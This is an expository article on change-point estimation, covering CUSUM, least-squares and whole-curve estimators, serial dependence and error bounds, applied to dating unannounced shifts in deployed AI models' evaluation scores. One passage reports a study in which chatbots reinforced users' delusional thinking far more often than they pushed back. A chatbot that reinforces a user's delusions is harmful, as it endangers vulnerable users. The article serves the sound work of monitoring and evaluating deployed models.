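# Locating a sudden shift in a deployed model's behaviour: change-point estimators and the effect of serial dependence

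## What does it mean to locate a shift in a model's behaviour?

Change-point analysis is the branch of statistics that studies sequences of measurements whose behaviour shifts at an unknown time. Manufacturers use it to find when a machine began making bad parts, and climate researchers use it to date breaks in temperature records. The same problem now arises with AI models served over the internet, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

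Suppose a team sends the same 200 prompts to a model every morning, under the same model name, and records the percentage of acceptable answers. Each round is an evaluation run, and the sequence of daily percentages is an evaluation series. For about two months the score varies within a few points of 82%. By the hundredth day it is clearly lower, around 76%, and the provider has announced nothing. The team has also been using the model to label documents throughout this period, and the team now has to decide which of those labels came from the altered model.

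Besides helping with the labels, a date would narrow the search for a cause. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) describes a factory that has to know when its quality measurements first moved before it can diagnose the faulty machine. Evaluators also need a date to decide which results to discard. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company unintentionally lowered the "Extended" thinking setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT on January 10, 2026, and restored it on February 4. Anyone who tested that setting in between measured a model with less thinking time than usual, and can identify the affected results only because OpenAI published the dates. Similarly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that a model that passed its safety tests on release may be a different model a month later. A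 team can't tell which of those tests are out of date unless it knows when the behaviour moved.

A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who are sliding into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. A second language model played the user in 20-turn conversations that began from 14 fixed prompts, and a judge model graded each reply for harmful behaviour (such as reinforcing a delusion) and helpful behaviour (such as pushing back or suggesting outside help). In early October 2025 the researchers tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that OpenAI points at whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. They compared their results with those from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had tested the same name in mid-August. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour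 about tenfold in August, but by October the balance had reversed, by a similar order of magnitude. GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, so a difference in the test set-up is unlikely to explain the reversal.

With only two test dates, however, the comparison can't show when the shift happened within a span of about seven weeks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an obvious candidate, an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model that, by the company's own measure, cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. But an unannounced change in early September would have produced the same two results. Only tests between the two dates could have distinguished these possibilities.

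### A series with one change

The standard starting point is a model with a single jump in the mean:

X_i = μ + δ·1{i > k*} + ε_i, for i = 1, …, n.

Aue, Rice and Sönmez (2017) use this form in *Detecting and dating structural breaks in functional data without dimension reduction* for series in which every observation is a whole curve. Here each observation is a single score, so every symbol is an ordinary number. X_i is the score on run i, n is the number of runs, and μ is the mean score before the change. The change point k* is the last run before the shift, and the indicator 1{i > k*} equals 0 through run k* and 1 afterwards. The change size δ is the mean after the change minus the mean before. ε_i is noise with mean zero, which covers randomness in the model's answers, inconsistent grading, and anything else that moves the score from day to day. In the team's case μ might be 82, δ might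 be −6 and k* might be 60, so that the mean is 82 through run 60 and 76 from run 61. The team observes only the hundred values of X_i, not μ, δ or k*.

It is often convenient to give the position of the change as a fraction of the series, θ, with k* equal to θn rounded down. Here θ is 0.6. Most of the theory describes what happens as n grows, and if k* stayed at 60 while n grew to a million, almost all the runs would come after the change. Holding θ fixed keeps a substantial share of the runs on each side.

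The model assumes a single, abrupt, lasting change that shifts the mean and leaves the noise unchanged. The GPT-5.2 episode does not fit these assumptions, since thinking time went down and then came back up. *Data segmentation algorithms* (2020), a review of the field, acknowledges that assuming several changes is often more realistic for past data, but argues that methods for shifts in the mean of a single series are still the foundation for harder cases. The restriction to means is easier to drop. *Optimal rate of convergence for nonparametric change-point estimators for nonstationary sequences* (Ben Hariz, Wylie and Zhang, 2007) allows the observations to have one distribution up to the change and another after it, so a change in the spread of the scores also counts.

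### Whether it changed, and when

Detection and location are separate problems. Detection means deciding whether δ is zero, while location means estimating k* on the assumption that δ is not zero. Aue and colleagues test for a change before dating it. The order matters because a location formula returns a run number for any series, including one in which nothing happened. Their estimator is of the CUSUM type, built on the running total of the observations minus the total expected if the mean had never changed. They show that when there is no change, the estimated position doesn't converge as the series grows but stays random, with a distribution over the whole length of the record. A team that skipped the test could easily mistake such a number for the date of a change.

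Evidence of a change can also be strong when the day it happened is almost unknown, as in the comparison by Kirgis and colleagues. More prompts on the same two dates would have strengthened the evidence of a change without narrowing the interval in which it could have happened.

Hore and Ramdas distinguish detecting a change from locating it by the hypotheses being tested. A detection procedure tests the single hypothesis that there is no change anywhere. To locate a change, they test for every candidate run t the hypothesis that t is the true change point, and keep the candidates that the tests fail to reject. The result is a set of plausible dates, which may be narrow or wide.

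All this assumes that data collection has finished and n is fixed, which statisticians call the offline or retrospective setting. In the online or sequential setting, data are still arriving, and the aim is usually to detect a change soon after it happens. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes monitoring deployed language models this way, by updating a statistic after every interaction and raising an alarm the first time the statistic crosses a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection of a real change.

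An alarm time is not an estimate of the change point. Saha and Ramdas (2025) explain in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* that when an alarm sounds, the user doesn't know whether it is false, and if it is genuine, knows only that something changed earlier. They also prove that part of this difficulty can't be removed. Many detectors are certain to raise a false alarm eventually if nothing ever changes. With such a detector, no method can use the record up to the alarm to choose a set of past dates that is guaranteed to contain the true change point with, say, 95 per cent probability, because the change may not have happened yet. The 95 per cent guarantee is possible only among the cases in which the alarm came after the change.

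Most methods for locating a shift assume that the number of observations, n, was fixed in advance, and they do not carry over to a record whose end depended on the data. Such records are more common in practice than one might think. If a team stops collecting on the day the scores look bad, n depends on the scores, and an error formula for fixed n no longer strictly applies.

### Serial dependence

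The noise terms ε_i may be related to one another across time, and this can't be detected from their variance alone. Suppose eight daily runs deviate from a steady mean, four by +3 points and four by −3. The deviations could be scattered, in the order +3, +3, −3, +3, −3, −3, −3, +3, or clumped, in the order +3, +3, +3, +3, −3, −3, −3, −3. Both series have a variance of 9, but their autocorrelation, meaning the correlation of the series with a copy of itself shifted by one run, is about −0.13 in the scattered series and 0.63 in the clumped one. The clumped series looks exactly like a six-point drop after the fourth run, even though the underlying mean is the same throughout.

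Real dependence is usually milder than that. A common model of it is the first-order autoregression, in which each day's noise is a fixed fraction of the previous day's plus a fresh random part. Aue and colleagues use a version for curves in their simulations. If the fraction is one half, the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring runs, 0.25 at a distance of two, 0.125 at three, and soon negligible. Any method of location has to compare averages over stretches of runs, and this dependence makes those averages less precise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of ten independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.95 points. For ten runs of the autoregressive series it is 1.5 points, because neighbouring errors tend to share a sign and cancel less.

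A series has either weak dependence or long memory, depending on how fast its correlations fade. Ben Hariz and colleagues distinguish the two by dividing the variance of the sum of n runs by n. The dependence is weak if this ratio stays bounded as n grows, and the series has long memory if the ratio grows without limit. Under weak dependence, averages behave much as they do with independent data, but are noisier. In the autoregressive example, the ratio levels off at 27, three times the variance of a single run.

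Serial dependence is correlation between different runs. If a grading model's strictness drifted over several weeks, for instance, it would push neighbouring scores in the same direction. Serial dependence is easy to confuse with correlation within a single run, which makes each X_i noisier than you would expect from the number of prompts. Kaplan asks a model each question in six paraphrases and, because the six answers tend to agree, counts the question rather than the paraphrase as the independent unit.

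### What "error bound" can mean

The team with the document labels needs to know how far off its estimate of the day could be. If it estimates run 60 and the error could be six runs either way, it can't tell whether the labels from runs 55 to 66 came from before or after the shift, but it can sort the rest. However, statisticians use "error bound" for three different kinds of guarantee, and not all of them would let the team put a number like six on its error.

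The weakest is a rate, which describes how the typical error scales with the length of the series, ignoring constants. Rates for random quantities use the notation O_P, read "big O in probability". By the definition in *Weak Convergence (IA). Sequences of Random Vectors* (2016), an error is O_P(a_n) if, for any small probability, there is a single constant λ such that, for every series length n, the error exceeds λ·a_n with at most that probability. An O_P(1) error, the case a_n = 1, may occasionally be large but does not tend to grow as the series gets longer.

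Ben Hariz and colleagues prove that for a broad family of estimators the error in θ is O_P(1/n) when the change size is fixed. Since k* is θn up to rounding, multiplying by n gives the error in runs, which is O_P(1). The estimate is therefore off by a bounded number of runs, in the probabilistic sense just given. Suppose λ is 8 for a probability of 5 per cent. The estimate of θ is then within 0.08 of the truth 95 per cent of the time with 100 runs, and within 0.008 with 1,000 runs, which is eight runs in both cases.

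The fraction improves only because the denominator grows. Nine hundred extra days of data do not make the estimated date any more accurate. The extra runs give more precise estimates of the two means, but only the runs near the change carry information about when it happened. According to the same paper, no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate, because the series has only n points. The rate alone does not give a usable margin of error, since λ might be 3 or 300.

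A confidence interval that is valid in the limit does give a margin of error. Aue and colleagues derive one from the distribution that the location error approaches as n grows, using estimates of the change size, the position and the noise. Its 95 per cent coverage is exact only in that limit. At n = 100 the true coverage may be higher or lower, and the theorem doesn't show which. To make the limit tractable, their derivation also lets the change size shrink towards zero as the series lengthens, and they report that the resulting intervals tend in practice to be wider than necessary.

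The strongest guarantee holds for a sample of any size. Hore and Ramdas construct a set of dates that contains the true change point with at least the stated probability, whatever the distributions before and after the change. *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) builds an interval with the same kind of guarantee around an estimate that the analyst already has. They argue that modern data are often too scarce to justify large-sample approximations, which may well be true of a hundred daily scores. The guarantee requires the runs before the change to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The runs after the change must also be exchangeable, and the two stretches must be independent of each other. The autoregressive series above fails this condition because neighbouring runs resemble each other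 more than distant ones do, and shuffling would destroy that resemblance.

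## How does the CUSUM estimator choose a location, and how far off is it with independent data?

The CUSUM compares the running total of the scores with the total there would have been if every run had scored the average of the whole series. After run k it equals

S_k = (X_1 + … + X_k) − (k/n)(X_1 + … + X_n).

The estimated change point, k̂, is the run at which S_k is farthest from zero in either direction, or the earliest such run if there is a tie. *Robust Estimation of Change-Point Location* (Gerstenberger, 2017) uses this form for single scores. Aue and colleagues also divide by √n, which does not change k̂ because it rescales every S_k equally.

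In an example with eight daily scores, the true mean is 82 for the first four runs and 76 for the last four. The scores' overall average is 79, so S_k is the running total of their deviations from 79.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 83 | 80 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 78 | 75 |
| Deviation from 79 | +4 | +1 | +5 | +2 | −2 | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| S_k | 4 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

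The largest value is 12, at run 4, so k̂ is 4, which is correct. The last entry is always zero because deviations from an average sum to zero.

Suppose the last four scores had instead been 80, 74, 76 and 74. They still average 76, but S_k is now 4, 5, 10, 12, 13, 8, 5, 0 and peaks at run 5, one run late. The fifth score was four points above the new mean, which put it above the overall average of 79, so the CUSUM kept rising for one more run.

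### Why only the noise near the peak matters

Without noise, the CUSUM of a series with one change is shaped like a tent. The team from the previous section has a mean score of 82 through run 60 and 76 from run 61 to run 100, so the overall average is 79.6. Each of the first 60 runs adds 2.4 to the CUSUM and each later run subtracts 3.6, so it climbs in a straight line to 144 at run 60 and falls in a straight line to zero at run 100. In general, it rises by (1−θ)|δ| per run before the change, peaks at nθ(1−θ)|δ|, and falls by θ|δ| per run after the change. If the scores go up instead of down, the CUSUM is negative and reaches its minimum at the change, which is why the estimator uses the absolute value.

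Noise can move the peak, but the error this causes in θ shrinks like 1/n. A rougher estimate, from the size of the noise and the slope of the tent, suggests only 1/√n. With independent noise of standard deviation σ, the CUSUM at the middle of the series has a standard deviation of σ√n/2. If σ is 3 points, that is 15 for a hundred runs and 150 for ten thousand. For a six-point change in the middle of the series, the tent slopes by 3 per run on each side, which suggests that the noise could shift the peak by about 5 runs in the short series and 50 in the long one. *Least Squares Estimation of a Shift in Linear Processes* (Bai, 1993) starts with a bound of roughly this kind, which Hawkins had reached for independent data in 1986, and then improves it to 1/n.

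The first bound is too pessimistic because neighbouring values of the CUSUM share almost all their noise. S_60 and S_63 contain the same first sixty scores, so an unusually high score on run 12 raises both equally. Whether the peak falls at run 60 or run 63 depends on runs 61, 62 and 63, plus a small correction for the overall average. Ben Hariz and colleagues similarly explain the 1/n rate by noting that finding the maximum depends much more on how much the noise varies close to the change than on its absolute size.

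### A fixed change

We can use this argument to describe the error itself. Suppose the scores drop. The CUSUM changes by −θ|δ| plus that run's noise with each step forward from the true change point, and by −(1−θ)|δ| plus noise with each step backward. (The correction for the overall average becomes negligible in a long series.) The CUSUM therefore follows a random walk with downward drift in each direction, and the error k̂ − k* is the position of the highest point across both walks.

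After m runs forward, the drift has lowered the walk by mθ|δ|, while the accumulated noise is typically about σ√m. The drift exceeds the noise once m is larger than about σ²/(θδ)², and after that a new high point becomes unlikely. This threshold does not depend on the length of the series, so the error is O_P(1) runs when the change size is fixed. Aue and colleagues prove that the error's distribution converges to that of the location of the highest point of the two walks.

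In simulations of independent data, the error measured in observations also stays about the same as the series gets longer. Aue, Gabrys and colleagues, in *Estimation of a change–point in the mean function of functional data*, simulated a thousand series for each of several lengths. Each observation was a random curve, and they dated the change with a CUSUM built from two numerical summaries of the curves. They report the error as a fraction of the series length. For a change in the middle, the root mean square error fell from 0.0108 with 60 observations to 0.0010 with 600. Because the series was also ten times longer, the error in observations barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.60. For a change a quarter of the way through, it was 2.0 observations with the shorter series and 2.2 with the longer one.

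### A shrinking change

The random-walk description is exact in the limit but hard to use, because it depends on the whole distribution of the noise, which a team rarely knows. The shape of that distribution matters when the walk usually reaches its highest point within two or three steps.

Statisticians get around this by letting the change size tend to zero as the series grows, slowly enough that nδ² still goes to infinity. The drift is then so gentle that the walk takes many steps before the drift wins. A sum of many independent noise terms is close to normal whatever the distribution of each term, so only the variance σ² survives in the limit. The walk turns into Brownian motion, a continuous random path W whose movement over any stretch of length v is normal with variance v. Bhattacharya (1987) derived a limit of this kind for independent observations. For single scores, the version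 that Aue and colleagues prove says that (δ²/σ²)(k̂ − k*) behaves in a long series like the value of v that maximises

W(v) − (1−θ)|v| for v < 0, and W(v) − θ|v| for v ≥ 0.

The subtracted part, known as a triangular drift, is again tent-shaped, with its peak at the true change. The typical error, measured in runs, therefore scales as σ²/δ². It quadruples when the change is half as large and halves when the noise variance is halved.

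The assumption that the change shrinks as the series gets longer is a mathematical device for representing a change that is small compared with the noise in one run, not a description of how the model behaves. Bai argues that large changes are easy to locate, so an interval matters most for small ones. He expects an interval derived for small changes to be, if anything, too wide for a large one.

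### A fall from 80% to 76%

Suppose a team asks a model 200 freshly drawn questions in every run, and the pass rate falls from 80% to 76% halfway through a long series of runs. If the questions are independent, the pass rate in one run has a standard deviation σ of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 0.028. The shift δ is 0.04, so σ²/δ² is 0.0008/0.0016, or 0.5.

Because the change is in the middle, both slopes of the drift are one half, so we need the distribution of the maximiser of W(v) − |v|/2. Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, simulated this distribution 100,000 times, using a random walk with normal steps in place of Brownian motion. The maximiser was within 7 of zero in 90 per cent of cases, within 11 in 95 per cent and within 20 in 99 per cent. Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, derives exact formulas for the density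 and distribution function.

Multiplying by 0.5 gives a margin of ±3.5 runs at 90 per cent confidence, ±5.5 at 95 per cent and ±10 at 99 per cent. If the team tests daily, the 95 per cent interval spans about eleven days, although the drop is 1.4 times the noise in a single run. The error has longer tails than a normal distribution, so going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence nearly doubles the margin instead of adding about a third.

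The limit for small changes gives nearly the same results here as the limit for a fixed change, even though a drop of 1.4 standard deviations is not especially small. The random walks for a fixed change can be worked out directly with normal noise, which is a good approximation for a pass rate over 200 questions. The estimate is then exactly right about 44 per cent of the time and within five runs about 95 per cent of the time.

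Since σ² is inversely proportional to the number of questions per run, a margin of ±5.5 runs of 200 questions is the same as ±1,100 questions, however the team divides them up. With 50 questions a day the margin is ±22 days, and with 800 it is under a day and a half. Asking 100 questions twice a day instead of 200 once gives ±11 half-days, which is still ±5.5 days. A smaller drop is much harder to locate. At 200 questions a day, the margin is ±22 days for a fall of two points and ±88 days for a fall of one point.

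These figures assume equal variance before and after the change. The variance is about 14% larger at a pass rate of 76% than at 80%, so late errors would be a little longer than early ones. Bai (2010) notes that a change in variance makes the limiting distribution asymmetric if the analyst ignores it. *The location of the maximum of asymmetric two-sided Brownian motion with triangular drift* (Stryhn, 1996) extends the distribution to unequal variances. The figures also assume independent runs, and positive correlation between runs would widen them.

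### Changes near the ends

The plain CUSUM locates a change less accurately when it comes late in the series. If θ is 0.9, nine tenths of the runs come before the change, so the overall average is very close to their mean. On average, the CUSUM then climbs by only 0.1|δ| per run before the change and falls by 0.9|δ| per run after it. Because the climb is so gradual, a little noise can move the peak far back into the longer stretch, so the estimate tends to err towards the middle of the series.

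The size of this effect follows from the Brownian limit. The maximum of a Brownian motion with downward drift has an exponential distribution, a standard result that *Exact asymptotic distribution of change-point mle* (2010), a study of shifts in the average of normally distributed data, also uses. The average maximum is 1/(2(1−θ)) on the early side and 1/(2θ) on the late side, so the early side has the higher maximum with probability θ. When the change comes nine tenths of the way through, nine estimates out of ten are too early. A similar calculation gives an average absolute error of ½(1/θ² + 1/(1−θ)² − 2) times σ²/δ². The large-sample figures for the fall from 80% to 76% are as follows.

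| Position of the change, θ | Chance that the estimate is too early | Average error, plain CUSUM | Average error, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 runs | 1.5 runs |
| 0.75 | 75% | 3.9 runs | 1.5 runs |
| 0.9 | 90% | 25 runs | 1.5 runs |

(The second column is for the plain CUSUM.) This matters when monitoring a deployed model, because the change of most interest is often recent.

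The last column belongs to the estimator that Bai studies. For every possible split of the series, he fits one mean to the runs before it and another to the runs after it, adds up the squared deviations, and takes the split with the smallest sum. He shows that this is the same as maximising the absolute value of

V_k = √(k(n−k)/n) × (mean after run k − mean up to run k).

Apart from its sign, the plain CUSUM S_k is the same difference in means multiplied by k(n−k)/n, without the square root. Least squares therefore uses a weighted CUSUM, |S_k| divided by √(k(n−k)/n). The divisor is largest in the middle, so the division raises the ends of the tent relative to its centre. Close to the change, it makes both sides equally steep relative to the noise. In Bai's limit the drift is |v|/2 on both sides for any θ, and the margin of ±5.5 runs is the same for a change at 0.9 as for one in the middle,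 provided the series is long enough.

Ben Hariz and colleagues put both estimators in one family. They multiply the difference between the two stretches by [(k/n)(1−k/n)]^(1−γ), where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Setting γ to 0 gives the plain CUSUM, and setting it to ½ gives least squares. The factor shrinks the difference most for candidates near either end. This is necessary because those candidates leave only a few runs on one side, and the average of a few runs can differ greatly from the rest by chance. With γ close to 1, the factor shrinks these differences very little, so a single odd score on the first day could easily produce the largest one.

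Less damping removes the pull towards the middle, but it also makes the estimator more likely to choose a location supported by very little data. For a long series with a clear change, least squares is the better choice according to the limit theory, unless the change is known to be near the middle. In a short series I expect the choice to be less obvious, and a large difference between the two estimates is a reason for caution.

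### When the change is small for the length of the series

The limits apply only when the series is long compared with σ²/δ², and real series are often too short. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point (2018)* takes US economic growth as an example. From 1970 to mid-2018, quarterly growth averaged 0.68 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. A fall of 0.25 percentage points in the mean would matter a great deal to the economy, but it is less than a third of a standard deviation. If the quarters were independent, σ²/δ² would be about 10 and the 95 per cent margin would be about 113 quarters, or 28 years, either way, which is too wide to date the change in a 48-year record.

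Confidence intervals computed from the data can understate the uncertainty in the location. Bai (2010) simulated single series of 100 independent observations with a change at observation 50, whose size he drew at random between minus one and plus one standard deviation. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true change point only 72 per cent of the time, even though their median length was 39 observations, and the 99 per cent intervals contained it only 81 per cent of the time. Aue and colleagues found their intervals wider than necessary, but the two results concern different situations. Intervals based on the Brownian limit tend to be too wide when a change is large, whereas many of Bai's changes were too small to locate reliably with 100 observations. The analyst also has to estimate δ from the same data, and the split that maximises the CUSUM tends to exaggerate the difference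 between the two means, which makes the interval too short.

Outliers also make the CUSUM estimate less precise, because an extreme score enters the running total at full size. For example, an evaluation run in which the server returned mostly errors might score 10% instead of 80%. Gerstenberger simulated series of 200 observations with a change in the middle, and multiplied four of the observations by 50 to create outliers. She compared CUSUM with a method that counts how often a later score exceeds an earlier one, so the size of an extreme score hardly matters. Without outliers, both estimates of θ had a standard deviation of 0.05. With outliers, the standard deviation rose to 0.15 for CUSUM and 0.06 for the alternative. Her noise was mildly correlated from one observation to the next, but this was true for both methods.

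### When nothing has changed

When the mean is constant, the estimator still returns a date, but the CUSUM has no underlying tent shape, and noise alone determines where its maximum falls. This noise is largest in the middle of the series because the CUSUM has to start and end at zero. With independent runs, the standard deviation of S_k is σ√(k(n−k)/n), so in a series of 100 runs it is 5σ at run 50 but only 2.2σ at run 5.

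Aue and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of k̂/n for this case. For single scores, it is the distribution of the point where a Brownian bridge (a Brownian motion tied to zero at both ends) is farthest from zero. That point is most often near the middle, so a false date from the plain CUSUM is likely to look plausible, with plenty of data on both sides. Least squares tends to put false dates near the beginning and the end instead. Its weighting gives V_k the same variance at every k, and near the ends each additional run changes the short average a lot, so there are many nearly independent chances for an extreme value.

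The height of the peak separates the two cases. If nothing has changed and the runs are independent, the largest value of |S_k|/(σ√n) exceeds 1.36 in only about 5 per cent of long series. For the fall from 80% to 76% halfway through a hundred runs, the noise-free peak is 3.5, far above that level. For a fall of one point, it is 0.9, which noise alone often reaches.

When a change is this weak, the estimated date is unreliable even if we correctly conclude that a change happened, because the estimates behave almost as they would with no change at all. In one of Gerstenberger's simulations, the mean shifted a quarter of the way through the series, by half the standard deviation of the fresh noise in each observation. The CUSUM estimates of θ averaged 0.46 with 50 observations and 0.34 with 500, still well above the true value of 0.25.

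## What is gained by comparing whole curves or distributions instead of single scores?

An average can stay the same while a model's behaviour changes a lot. Suppose a judge model grades every answer for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful, and for months every answer scores 2. After an update, 80% of the answers score 0 and 20% score 10. The average is still 2, so a CUSUM of daily averages has no peak marking the update, and adding runs would not produce one.

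The change is obvious in the distribution function, F(x), which gives the share of answers that score x or less. Before the update, F is 0 for scores below 2 and 1 from 2 upwards. Afterwards it is 0.8 from 0 until 10, where it jumps to 1. The new curve is 0.8 higher than the old one between 0 and 2, and 0.2 lower between 2 and 10. The mean doesn't move because these two areas cancel, since 2 × 0.8 equals 8 × 0.2. Squaring the difference before adding it up prevents the cancellation and gives the squared L² distance between the curves, 2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04 = 1.6. Its square root, about 1.26, is the norm of the change, ‖δ‖.

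### From a run to a curve

Besides the distribution function, a team could represent an evaluation run as a density, which is a smoothed histogram of the scores, or as the average score in each category of prompts. Mathematically, a list of category averages is also a function, with one value per category. In other fields the raw data often form a curve already. Torgovitski (2014), in *A Darling-Erdős-type CUSUM-procedure for functional data II*, turned a German power company's quarter-hourly load measurements for 2012 into 366 daily curves.

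The choice of curve determines which changes are visible. If a model gets worse at medical questions and better at coding questions by the same amount, the distribution of all its scores may hardly change, but the averages for those two categories will. With pass/fail grading, the distribution function adds no information because the pass rate already determines it.

The CUSUM works as before, except that it is now a curve as well. At each point x it is

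S_k(x) = F_1(x) + … + F_k(x) − (k/n)(F_1(x) + … + F_n(x)),

where F_i is the distribution function from run i. Aue, Rice and Sönmez measure the size of this curve by its norm ‖S_k‖, the square root of the integral of S_k(x)², and estimate the change point as the run at which the norm is largest. When each observation is a single number, the norm is just the absolute value, and the method reduces to the ordinary CUSUM estimator. If the update in the harm example came after run 60 of 100, the norm would form a tent with a peak of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.26, or about 30, at run 60.

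### Principal components

Earlier methods used functional principal component analysis to reduce each curve to a few numbers before looking for a change. The first component is the shape that accounts for the largest share of the variance among the curves. The second accounts for the largest share of the remaining variance, among shapes orthogonal to the first (two curves are orthogonal if the integral of their product is zero). Each number is the curve's score on one component, which is the integral of the curve's product with that component.

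Berkes, Gabrys and colleagues, in *Detecting changes in the mean of functional observations*, compute a CUSUM for the scores on each of the first d components. They square each CUSUM and divide it by the variance of that component's scores, so that the noisiest component doesn't dominate. They then add up the results and take the run with the largest total as the estimated change point. As a general rule, they recommend keeping enough components to explain 85% of the variance.

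Aue, Gabrys and colleagues worked out how far off this date is likely to be when the curves are independent. The error depends on D², which is the squared change along each retained component, divided by that component's variance and summed over the components. If the change size is fixed, the error is O_P(1) runs. If the change shrinks as the series grows, D²(k̂ − k*) has the same limit as the scaled error for single scores, so the typical error is 1/D² runs. This formula has no separate noise term because D² already measures the change relative to the noise.

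In their simulations, adding a component made the estimates more accurate. The noise curves were Brownian bridges, and the change added a straight line rising from 0 to 1. For a change a quarter of the way through, the root mean square error was about two observations with two components. A third component cut it to 1.1 observations with 600 curves and 1.5 with 60. This improvement is expected because a straight line is equally large, relative to the noise, along every component of a Brownian bridge, so the third adds as much to D² as each of the first two. The plain CUSUM also biased the estimates towards the middle. With 60 curves and two components, they were on average 0.9 observations late for a change at one quarter and 0.9 early for a change at three quarters.

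### A change that the components miss

If the change is orthogonal to every retained component, D is zero and the retained scores have the same mean before and after the change. The estimated date therefore carries no information about the true date. Collecting more runs does not help, because the method discards the part of each curve that changed.

This problem is less severe for large changes. The analyst has to estimate the components from a series that includes the change, so the difference between the early and late curves adds to the variance. Berkes and colleagues calculate that it adds θ(1−θ)δ(s)δ(t) to the covariance between points s and t. A large enough change therefore becomes a leading component itself.

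Aue, Rice and Sönmez give the exact condition for a simple case. Suppose all the noise follows a single shape that is orthogonal to the change, with variance α, and the analyst keeps one component. In a long series the method misses the change if

α > θ(1−θ)‖δ‖².

For the harm-scale update, the right-hand side is 0.4 if the change comes in the middle of the series and 0.144 if it comes nine tenths of the way through, so recent changes are easier to miss. Sampling 200 independent answers contributes at most 0.0125 to the total variance of a distribution function on a 0-to-10 scale, which is too little to hide this update in either position. Noise large enough to hide it would have to come from something else, such as a judge model whose strictness varies from day to day.

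Such a judge could hide a change. Suppose there are only two categories of prompts, medical and coding, and the judge's strictness moves their average scores up and down together with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each average also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance is then 19 along the direction in which the averages move together and 1 along the direction in which they move apart. Halfway through the series, the medical average rises by 4 points and the coding average falls by 4, so ‖δ‖² is 32.

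The change adds a quarter of 32, or 8, to the variance of the difference, which becomes 9. The shared movement has a larger variance, 19, so it is still the first component, and an analyst who keeps only that component can't locate the change. But it explains only 68% of the total variance, so an analyst who follows the 85% rule would also keep the second component, which contains the change. The rule fails if the averages move by only 1 point each. The change then adds 0.5 to the variance of the difference, and the first component explains 93% of the total, so an analyst who follows the rule keeps only that component and can't locate the change.

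### Using the whole curve

The estimator of Aue, Rice and Sönmez compares whole curves without first reducing them to chosen components, which could leave out the change. Its limit theorem for small changes is almost the same as the one for single scores. The typical error in locating the change is σ²/‖δ‖² runs, where δ is the change and σ² is the variance of the noise along the direction of δ. If the runs are correlated, σ² is the long-run variance in that direction.

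Only the component of the noise along the change δ affects the estimated date. Near the peak of the CUSUM's squared norm, a step away from the true change point lowers the squared norm by an amount proportional to ‖δ‖², and noise raises or lowers it by an amount proportional to the integral of the noise curve times δ. That integral is zero when the noise is orthogonal to δ, so in the limit such noise has no effect on the date, however large it is.

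As a result, one change can be much harder to locate than another of the same size. In the two-category example, if both averages rise by 4 points, the noise variance along the change is 19. The typical error is 19/32, or about 0.6 runs, and the 95 per cent margin for a change in the middle is ±6.5 runs. If one average rises by 4 points and the other falls by 4, the noise variance along the change is 1. With normal noise and a long series, the estimated run is exactly right more than 99 times out of 100. A team that looks only at the overall average gets the same ±6.5-run margin in the first case but cannot find the change in the second.

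The harm-scale update is an even more extreme case. After it, sampling noise changes only the share of answers that score 0, which raises or lowers the distribution function by the same amount everywhere between 0 and 10. This constant shift is orthogonal to the change made by the update, because the areas where the update raised and lowered the distribution function cancel. According to the limit theory, sampling noise therefore causes no error in the estimated date.

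Using the distribution function is only slightly less accurate than using the average, even when the average would have been enough. Suppose the scores within a run are independent and normally distributed, and the whole distribution moves up or down slightly. If sampling is the only source of noise, the same formula gives a typical error π/3 times that of the daily average, or about 5% larger.

### Simulations and Australian temperatures

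Aue, Rice and Sönmez compared their estimator with methods that kept enough components to explain 85%, 90% or 95% of the variance. They built random curves from 21 basic shapes and spread a change of constant size over one, five or twenty of them. For each setting they simulated 1,000 series of 50 curves, with the change a quarter of the way through.

The whole-curve dates were usually at least as precise as the component dates, and became more precise as the change spread over more shapes. This agrees with the theory. When the noise variance declines slowly from one shape to the next, the variance along a change spread over twenty shapes is about a twelfth of the variance along the first shape. The component methods were sensitive to how much variance the components were required to explain. Often only the best of the three choices matched the whole-curve estimator, and in practice an analyst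 would not know which choice was best.

In series of 50 or 100 curves with no change, their test at the 5 per cent level gave false positives in 3 to 8 per cent of cases. With heavy-tailed noise in series of 100 curves, the component methods gave unreasonable dates for the change, while the whole-curve method worked in all but the most extreme case, where it deteriorated somewhat. Heavy tails matter less for distribution functions, which always lie between 0 and 1, than for category averages on an unbounded scale.

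They then applied the methods to daily minimum temperatures at eight Australian weather stations, treating each year as one curve. Their test found a change at every station. They repeated the component method with one to ten components. At six of the eight stations, the year it estimated most often matched the whole-curve estimate. At Cape Otway the two differed by a year.

Gayndah, with 116 annual curves between 1893 and 2009, was the exception. The whole-curve estimate was 1962, with a 95% interval from 1952 to 1966. The component method gave 1953 with one component, 1962 with three, and 1968 with every other number up to ten. The first component captured nearly 90% of the estimated change but explained only 40% of the variance. Adding components to explain 85% or more of the variance therefore added a lot of noise and very little of the change. Aue, Rice and Sönmez therefore consider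 the whole-curve date perhaps more trustworthy, and note that 1968 falls outside its interval.

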